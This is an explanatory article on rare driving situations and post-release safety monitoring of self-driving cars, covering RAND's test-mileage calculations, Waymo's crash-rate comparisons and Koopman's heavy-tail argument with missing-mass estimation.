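# Rare driving situations and the monitoring of self-driving cars after release

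## What makes a driving situation rare, and why rarity matters for safety

A self-driving car steers and brakes without a human driver. Several companies run such cars as taxis on city streets, some of them with nobody in the driver's seat. Most situations the cars meet are routine, but some seldom happen, such as a sofa on the freeway or a funeral procession crossing on red. There are too many of these rare situations for a developer to test a car on all of them before release, and a car that handles one badly can kill somebody. Part of the safety work therefore happens after release, when companies, regulators and the public watch the cars and try to find what the tests missed.

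### The system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. This definition comes from *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The driver-assistance systems in many private cars can also steer and brake at the same time, but a person has to stay fully attentive throughout. In the more automated cars, nobody on board has to be ready to take over, so if the ADS misreads a situation, there may be no one in the car to correct it.

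An ADS may be designed to work only in certain conditions, which are called its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. Another vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system designed to work only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

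A narrow ODD shortens the list of things to test, since a car that never drives in snow needs no snow tests. But nobody can guarantee that the car will stay inside its ODD, because a burst water main or a crew setting out cones can change the conditions mid-trip. For this reason, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an ADS also needs an acceptably safe response to being forced out of its ODD at short notice.

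### Kinds of edge case

People in the industry call an awkward, rare situation an edge case, and sometimes use the term to excuse an embarrassing incident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything missing from, or under-represented in, the system's training data, whether or not a person would find it odd.

The reason is that an ADS relies heavily on machine learning. Developers supply many recorded examples, and a program extracts statistical patterns from them. Koopman imagines a system trained only on dry roads and wet roads. A damp road falls between the two groups of examples, so the system may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen road is so different from both groups that the examples give the system no basis for any response.

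The simplest kind of edge case is a rare object. Koopman has seen stop signs on naval air stations that hold road traffic for crossing jet fighters, and few training sets will contain such a sign. An event can also be rare when the objects in it are common. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a tree falling on a street 50 metres ahead of a vehicle. Hardly any data sets include a falling tree, although every data set includes trees and streets.

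Ordinary things in combinations the car wasn't trained on are harder to foresee. One example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign up, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to the side that reads "slow". The two scenes look nearly identical even though they require quite different behaviour. A high-visibility vest or a visible construction site would help to tell them apart, but Koopman points out that the site may be around a corner.

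Other things are common on the road but absent from the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear yellow.

Roadworks count as a rare situation here, although any commuter knows them. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are under-represented in the data gathered by instrumented fleets, and that they were still a persistent cause of failure for commercial systems in 2026. The study turned dashcam videos from 17 US cities into simulations and tested five planning programs on 2,201 roadwork scenes. It kept only scenes in which the human driver's recorded path scored above 90. The simulator gave each program the exact positions of the objects around it, so perception errors could not explain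 the failures. The best program averaged 57.5, and the three that relied on learning alone scored between 17.7 and 32.7. They failed to make the lane changes that the temporary channels required. These were research programs, not any company's ADS, so the scores don't measure how often robotaxis fail at roadworks. They do show that training on a million samples of driving data, as these programs had, can leave a system unprepared for a situation people consider ordinary.

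Koopman concludes from this definition that any mistake by an ADS is an edge case unless an equipment defect caused it, because the mistake itself shows that the system had too little training for that situation. Used this way, the term can't explain any particular failure, since it applies to all of them, but it does rule out the excuse that a failure was too strange to count.

### Why the list never closes

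Nobody has a full list in advance of the types of situation that occur on the road, and those types keep changing, so developers cannot work through every edge case.

Some of the variety comes from local customs. Koopman's examples include chairs used to hold parking spaces, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, students racing across a busy road from the bus just before lectures start, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic the moment the light turns green. A developer who gathers data in only one city will miss the customs of others. New situations also arise over time as towns redesign junctions, legislators change traffic rules, and new kinds of vehicles, such as rental scooters, appear within a season.

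Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, call the operating domain too large to cover exhaustively. The domain also changes, so even a complete set of tests would go out of date.

### Light tails and heavy tails

An open set of driving situations is a serious worry only if the situations nobody has yet met are likely enough in total to matter. That depends on how probability is spread between common and rare types. Rare types together account for almost none of the probability in a light-tailed distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one there are so many of them that they account for a large share, even though each is very unlikely.

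The table below imagines two cities. In both, cars meet 1,000 unusual situations in every million miles. All the figures are invented.

| Unusual situations per million miles | Light-tailed city | Heavy-tailed city |
|---|---|---|
| Common types | 10 types, 90 times each: 900 | 10 types, 50 times each: 500 |
| Occasional types | 10 types, 9 times each: 90 | 100 types, 2 times each: 200 |
| Very rare types | 10 types, once each: 10 | 30,000 types, 0.01 times each: 300 |
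| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a developer drives ten million test miles in each city. In the light-tailed city, the test cars will almost certainly meet all thirty types, and they will meet even the rarest about ten times. In the heavy-tailed city, they will meet fewer than one in ten of the very rare types, and the types they haven't met will make up more than a quarter of future unusual situations. Fixing how the cars handle a very rare type after one of them has met it helps little, because each such type accounts for only one in 100,000 unusual situations. Koopman developed this difficulty into a general argument in 2018.

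He expects real roads to resemble the heavy-tailed city, but he offers no measurements in the essay to support this. A car can also handle a situation well without having met it before. For example, a car that brakes for any large obstacle will cope with both a sofa and a refrigerator. People handle unfamiliar situations in much the same way. Koopman once slowed for a dog in the middle of the road, with a person standing at the roadside, because something about the scene felt wrong. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. In his view, machine learning lacks this common sense, and companies partly compensate with remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers the ADS's questions.

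A situation's risk depends on both how often it occurs and how much harm it does. Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot in reverse. Someone who studied a million tickets to learn what a lottery pays would probably find no jackpot among them, and would miss the prize that matters most to ticket buyers. Similarly, a large sample of driving may contain no severe crash of a given kind.

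### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The car industry has a formal scheme for sorting what developers know from what they do not. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually cite as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when the system works as built but its sensing or specification is inadequate for the situation. For example, an uncommon road sign can create such a hazard if nobody wrote a requirement for it.

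ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know of them in advance and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) lists the four resulting areas as known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. An ordinary red light is known and safe. Low sun that blinds a camera is known and unsafe until engineers deal with it. Yellow clothing was unknown and unsafe until somebody noticed the missed detections. A sofa that no one thought of is unknown and safe if the car would brake for it correctly.

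Under this scheme, engineers try to discover unknown hazards, then change the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the approach is original because it explicitly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how dangerous they are. A few unknown scenarios can pose more risk than hundreds of known ones if they are frequent or severe enough.

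Testing before release works mainly on the known areas, because engineers can set up tests only for situations they have thought of. For the unknown areas, ISO 21448 recommends exploring real roads for new scenarios and running test fleets for long periods, according to the summary by Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The advantage of a long fleet test is that it counts failures from any cause, so nobody has to list the situations beforehand.

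The standard gives an example for automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that a car brakes for no reason and is struck from behind. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year to get the average distance between such collisions under human driving. The new system must not brake without cause more often than these collisions occur. The engineers then calculate how far test cars must drive to show that the system meets this limit. The calculation assumes that the unwanted events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but the rate may well drift on roads that keep changing. The required distances also become impractical for more automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of shortening such tests and found shortcomings in all of them, and no alternative that could fully replace driving on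 real roads.

### Learning after release

Because some risk remains after the tests, ISO 21448 also requires a manufacturer to define, before release, a process for monitoring its cars in the field. The process includes checking whether the manufacturer estimated the remaining risk correctly. This estimate is often part of a safety case, which Chen and colleagues define as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. An unexpected event on the road may be evidence against that argument.

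Such surprises come to light through the company's own fleet data, through incident reports to authorities, and through complaints or footage from the public.

Fleet data is the richest of these. A car can record the moments around an emergency manoeuvre and send them to its maker. But Reichenbächer and colleagues note that storage, bandwidth and the protection of personal data limit what production vehicles can transmit. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which moments to keep. A rule that saves every instance of hard braking will miss mistakes that a car makes while driving smoothly. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in situations for which they lack training.

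Incident reports are narrower. American companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This definition excludes near misses, which are dangerous events without an impact, although the agency says it will also consider information on non-crash incidents. The omission matters because the failure behind a near miss can also cause a crash, and it has more chances to do so as the fleet grows.

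Members of the public don't monitor cars systematically, but they notice things that a car's software and crash forms miss. In October 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* reported that NHTSA was reviewing a defect petition (an outside request for an investigation) over alleged speeding by Tesla robotaxis in school zones (Walford, 2026). Such speeding may not cause a crash, and a car that failed to recognise the school zone would not flag it. NHTSA also treats media reports and customer complaints as notice of a crash, so a news story can oblige a company to report a crash that its own data missed.

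If the information points to a safety defect, the manufacturer must carry out a recall, which means formally reporting the defect to NHTSA and providing a remedy. For an ADS, the remedy may be a software update that doesn't require taking the car to a garage.

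## RAND's 2016 calculation of the test miles needed, and Waymo's mileage since

A developer that cannot list every rare situation could instead test its car over enough miles for the crash record alone to show whether it is safe. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, calculated how many miles that would take, with human drivers as the standard to beat. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. When the paper was published, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million test miles.

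### The distance without a death

The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anybody. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and if the miles are independent of each other, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. A dangerous fleet can have a lucky run, so n must be large enough to make such luck improbable. For a confidence level C, the requirement is:

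(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so:

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95% confidence, the required distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, more than any developer then had, would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

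This distance is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles.

### Measuring a death rate and beating the human one

A tester may want to estimate the fleet's death rate, not just show that it is below some limit. Chance makes a count of x deaths vary by roughly the square root of x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20% takes 96 observed deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause that many in 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 400 years to drive.

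Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer still if the improvement is modest. Write H for the human death rate and A for the fleet's. The distance is then:

n = A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − A))²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring a fleet safer when it is no better than human drivers, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising a fleet that really is better. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human one would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for this comparison, but a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the gap between the two rates is squared in the formula, proving a smaller improvement takes far more miles. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

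The table gives their results for deaths, injuries and crashes, with the time that 100 cars would need.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
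| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Measuring injury or crash rates takes fewer miles than measuring death rates, because injuries and crashes happen more often. Estimating any of these rates with 20% precision takes 96 events, and human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. Large differences between self-driving cars and human drivers also take fewer miles to detect than small ones. For both reasons, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) could treat 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board as enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of low-severity events.

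RAND had published the study earlier in 2016 as a report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. The journal version has the same worked figures but adds a warning that developers improve their cars' software during a test that lasts years, so the car at the end differs from the car at the start, and proving it safe may take even more miles. In the journal version, Kalra also disclosed that her spouse was principal engineer of Google's driverless car project, and stated that neither he nor Google had influenced the work.

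### Waymo's record through June 2026

Kalra and Paddock's assumption of a small test fleet no longer holds. Their 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, whereas Waymo's robotaxis drove roughly 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026, bringing their total to 271.3 million.

On its public data page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of these miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo also had 95% fewer serious injuries and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The comparison covers hundreds of crashes, far too many for luck to explain the gap.

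The comparison depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts every crash with an alleged injury, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a separate result.

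Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate to make it comparable with its own. It counts the vehicles involved in human crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes instead would understate the human rate by more than 40%. It also weights the human rate in each district by how much its own cars drive there, since crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

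The most debatable adjustment is for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
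|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rates are fairly close together, but the human benchmarks differ by a factor of more than three, so much of the variation in the last column comes from the benchmarks.

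Waymo also publishes 95% confidence intervals, which treat crashes as independent random events. For a count of 182, this method gives a range of roughly 157 to 210, so the overall reduction would lie between about 79% and 85%. The interval covers only chance variation in the number of crashes, not errors in the benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put an interval on the unreported crashes.

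### Outside checks

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes, they kept 159, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

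Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower.

This is close to Waymo's own 82%, but the two analyses use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and includes no estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo's figure gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. When Teoh and colleagues compared all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was only 35%. Waymo does better than human drivers in both analyses, but the size of its lead depends on which human drivers it is compared with.

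Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which airbags deployed show a similar reduction. The researchers do not regard a crash rate below the human average as proof that a car is safe, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

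Their check is also not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most, but this mix cannot show how often cars crash.

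Insurance claims provide another measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. It found two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than for human drivers. The reduction was still 90% when compared with drivers of the latest cars, so the age of ordinary cars does not explain the gap.

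These results support the view of Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices. Adkins wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported. That is the right way to judge whether Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile in these cities, and they have. It works less well for questions about deaths, new places, new software and particular rare situations.

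### Deaths

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths, and Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries. The combined result is strong, since the percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Even allowing for chance, the plausible range for a count of three extends only to about nine. But there are too few severe crashes to show what share would be fatal over a longer distance.

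The IIHS study had no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is limited evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in the study's data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash involvement, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Measuring Waymo's death rate to within 20% would still take billions of miles. Showing that it is lower than the human rate may take far fewer if the difference is large. If Waymo's true death rate were 90% below RAND's human figure, about 435 million miles would probably be enough to show that it is lower. Waymo could reach that total within a year at its spring 2026 pace.

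### New cities

Early results from a new city are weak evidence about rare crashes. Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about two over 8.6 million miles. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none. Atlanta already has enough miles for a meaningful comparison of crashes with any injury, which are much more frequent.

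Jang tried to predict crash rates in cities where an insurer has no local record, using Waymo's crashes in four cities and measures of how similar the cities are. For Miami, the 95% range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the rates of 2.9 to 10.2 that Jang calculated for the original four cities. They are therefore poor guides to actual crash rates, and the width of the ranges is more informative. When Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its rate from the others, a single average for all cities predicted poorly. Methods that allowed cities to differ predicted much better, but four cities were too few to show which measure of similarity worked best.

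Experience in one city is still useful in another. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car poses much the same problem in Phoenix as in Miami. Experience with local customs and road layouts may not carry over, and Koopman describes both as sources of edge cases.

### New software

Every software release raises a similar problem. Jang treats each one as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. Waymo's headline figures combine miles from all releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. Recent releases account for more of the total miles because the fleet has grown quickly. But Waymo's public downloads list miles by place, not by software version, so outsiders cannot calculate the current release's crash rate.

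Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the updated system, because an update usually leaves much of the system unchanged. The developer can run the old and new versions through the same recorded situations and look for cases that the new one handles worse. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against set criteria before approving it. If releases that pass this process keep performing well on the road, the earlier miles are evidence about the process as well as the old software. IIHS researchers found Google's cars 64% below the human crash rate in 2017 and Waymo's 68% below it in 2026, after years of changes to the system.

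Insurers have a formal way of using an old record without trusting it completely. They estimate a new risk as a weighted average of its own record and the record of similar risks. The weight on its own record is:

Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the number of miles driven, and K is a constant that is larger when past risks have differed little from each other. For a new software release, Z, the weight given to its own record, starts at zero, so the estimate of its risk depends entirely on the record of earlier releases. As the release accumulates miles, its own crashes count for more. This happens sooner if the risks of earlier releases varied widely, because K is then small.

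Jang's model includes software versions in this way and shows more variation between versions than between cities. That result is hard to trust without published mileage for each version, because one version may have had more crashes just by driving more miles. Waymo has the mileage and could settle the question by publishing it.

Even a well-made comparison between versions can miss new mistakes, because rerunning recorded situations catches a mistake only if the relevant situation is in the collection. A release can therefore improve the average and still introduce a failure in a situation that nobody recorded.

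### A failure that repeats in one rare situation

Suppose a certain situation comes up once in ten million miles and the car injures somebody every time. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, this would add about 27 injury crashes to the 182. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%, a change that chance alone could produce, even though the car failed every time the situation came up.

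Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly meet difficult situations, such as another driver running a red light. If the cars could not handle these situations, Waymo says, its crash rate would be higher. This is convincing for situations that occur often enough to affect the crash rate, but the invented situation is too rare to affect it.

A repeated failure may also cause no crash for a long time. Waymo had to recall its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, even though its injury rate remained far below that of human drivers. One incident can matter more for an ADS than for a human driver because cars running the same software may all repeat the mistake, while a person's mistake is mostly their own. A viral video can therefore be good evidence that such a failure exists, even though it is poor evidence of the cars' average safety.

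### Evidence that came from deployment

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2024 it had driven about 50 million driverless miles, and more than four-fifths of its present total has come since then. Waymo had to decide whether to let the cars carry passengers without a driver before it had the record that now shows a large reduction in injuries.

Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release therefore still holds. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing, but expected some uncertainty to remain. They also proposed pilot programmes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Waymo's gradual expansion from city to city resembles such a pilot, but no American rule requires every operator to publish the mileage outsiders would need to judge the results.

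Kalra later argued for accepting some of this uncertainty. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that Kalra and David Groves found that introducing self-driving cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But it is hard to know when a car has become just better, because under Kalra and Paddock's formula, smaller improvements in the death rate take more miles to detect. Only a fleet already in service could drive that many miles.

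## Koopman's argument that fixing each surprise may not be enough

In a 2018 position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, Philip Koopman questioned how much safer self-driving cars can get as they drive more and developers repair each failure. A developer may notice a failure the first time it happens, even if it is too rare to change the fleet's crash rate, and can then repair it. But if unusual situations come in enough different types, Koopman argued, a developer can keep repairing failures for years and hardly reduce the rate of new ones.

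### Drive, fail, fix

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post that includes the paper's abstract, Koopman calls this approach a drive/fail/fix process. Test cars drive until one mishandles a situation. Engineers work out what was unusual about it, add training data or change the software, and send the cars out again.

Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman chose that distance because it is ten times the 100 million miles he assumed per critical mishap. The test cars will meet about 1,000 surprises, and what the developer gains from them depends on how many types of surprise there are.

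If there are 100 types of unsafe surprise, each turns up once in 100 million miles, so the test cars meet every type about ten times and, with luck, the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each turns up only once in 100 billion miles, and the test cars meet about 1% of them. Fixing those means repairing nearly ten times as many faults as in the first case, but it raises the average distance between unsafe surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

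The "ceiling" is a practical limit, since cars would eventually encounter every type of surprise if they drove enough. But with 100,000 types, just halving the rate of unsafe surprises would take about 69 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need about 350 years to drive that far.

Koopman expected road testing to help somewhat, because developers could generalise from what they had seen to whole classes of unusual situation. But he thought a car would also need to detect when it was meeting a surprise, so that it could stay safe without knowing exactly what the surprise was.

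### How fast the unseen share shrinks

Koopman's two cases are extremes, and a formula covers the ground between them. Let p_i be the probability that the next unusual situation is of type i. Let n be the number of unusual situations the cars have met so far, including repeats of types that engineers have already fixed. The probability that none of the n was of type i is (1 − p_i)^n. The missing mass is the probability that the next unusual situation is of a type not yet seen, and its expected value is:

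M(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the same sum for a simple machine learner that memorises every example and fails on anything new. The drive, fail, fix approach works like this learner if every repair succeeds but covers only one type of situation. M(n) is then also the share of unusual situations that the car still gets wrong.

With 1,000 equally likely types, the missing mass M(n) is (1 − 1/1000)^n, or about e^(−n/1000). It falls to 37% after 1,000 unusual situations and to about 0.005% after 10,000. With Koopman's 100,000 types, it is still 99% after 1,000 situations.

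Real types are unlikely to be equally common. In many kinds of data, such as the words in a text, frequencies roughly follow a power law: the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−b). If the list of types is endless, b must be above 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. The closer b is to 1, the heavier the tail. Hutter showed that the missing mass then falls only as:

M(n) ∝ n^(−(b−1)/b)

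The exponent follows from a rough argument. After n unusual situations, the cars have almost certainly met every type with a probability well above 1/n, and few of the types with a probability well below it. The boundary is where i^(−b) is about 1/n, at rank n^(1/b). The total probability of the types beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−(b−1)). Substituting n^(1/b) for r gives the formula.

At b = 1.25 the exponent is −0.2, so ten times the driving multiplies the missing mass by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, a cut of about 37%. A tenfold cut takes 100,000 times the driving. The table gives both figures for other tails. In its last row, the probabilities shrink by a constant factor from each type to the next, which is a much lighter tail than any power law.

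| Shape of the tail | Cut in missing mass from ten times the driving | Driving needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, b = 1.1 | 19% | 100 billion times as much |
| Power law, b = 1.25 | 37% | 100,000 times |
| Power law, b = 1.5 | 54% | 1,000 times |
| Power law, b = 2 | 68% | 100 times |
| Power law, b = 3 | 78% | about 30 times |
| Constant factor between types | 90% | 10 times |

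Even with a heavy tail, the early decline is useful. At b = 1.25, the missing mass falls from 100% to about 27% after the first 1,000 unusual situations, because they include the common types, and to about 17% after 10,000. Reducing it to 1.7% would take a billion unusual situations. If one occurred every million miles, as in Koopman's example, encountering a billion would take more than 300 years of all the driving in the United States.

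Growth makes the problem more visible. Suppose a company's total mileage and its yearly mileage both rise tenfold. At b = 1.25, an average mile is then 37% less likely to involve a new type of situation, but the fleet encounters about six times as many new types a year. Passengers would be safer, but there would be more news stories about robotaxis behaving in unfamiliar ways.

### Estimating what is left from a log of surprises

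A developer doesn't know the probabilities p_i, but it can estimate the missing mass from its own records using the Good-Turing estimate. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of surprises logged. If a company has logged 2,000 surprises and 300 types appear only once, the estimate is 300/2,000, which means about 15% of the next surprises will be of a new type.

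The method works because types seen once are the closest in the log to types not seen at all. The expected number of types that appear exactly once among n surprises is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 surprises. In a long log, one more surprise hardly changes the expected missing mass.

The estimate is also fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives its worst-case mean squared error as about 0.62/n, which means a typical error of no more than 1.8 percentage points for 2,000 surprises. An error that size matters little if the true value is 15%, but it could exceed a true value of 0.5%. In *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) therefore studied the error as a fraction of the true value. They gave a new proof that no method can make this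 relative error shrink to zero for every distribution as the log grows. The Good-Turing estimate does so for power-law tails but can fail for lighter ones, so it is most dependable in the case Koopman worries about.

The mathematics assumes that each surprise is an independent draw from an unchanging world. Real roads change, and their surprises can come in clusters. In a snowstorm, a hundred cars can meet the same surprise in one evening. This adds a hundred entries to the log but no type seen only once, so the estimate comes out too low. The log also omits surprises that no car or person detected.

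A further assumption is that everyone agrees on how to sort events into types. A sofa and a refrigerator on the freeway could be two types or one type called "large obstacle". If the company in the example used broader categories, the number of types seen once might fall from 300 to 30, and the estimate would fall from 15% to 1.5% without any change on the road. For safety, it makes sense to put two situations in the same type if the same response deals with both, but whether the same response works depends on the car.

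Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured how the number of categories affects the amount of data needed to cover them. They used machine learning to sort about 14,000 three-second scenes, filmed by drones on German highways, into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then simulated how many scenes a data set would need for 95% confidence that it contained every known category and one hypothetical new category. If the new category made up one scene in 1,000, the data set would need about 3,900 scenes with 64 categories but 30,000 with 128. Their own collection would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but not with 128.

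When a new category appeared in one scene in 100,000, all three schemes required about 300,000 scenes, because finding that category took longer than finding all the others. Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulations than their precision target required, so the figures are approximate. They found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

Practitioners have the same difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with people who test automated driving at several companies. The interviewees kept adding recorded and generated scenarios to their collections, but reported no established way to tell when a collection was comprehensive enough.

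### Is the tail of real driving heavy?

Koopman argues that if the tail is heavy, the drive, fail, fix process will stall. In the abstract he wrote only that a heavy tail "could" make the process inadequate, and on a slide in the NASA talk he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There seems to be no published measurement of b for the types of situation that self-driving cars meet. The value of 1.25 is an illustration, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

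Koopman expects a long list of very rare problems on the road, and a study of ordinary software found a similar pattern. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites E. Adams's study of faults in large IBM systems. Over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

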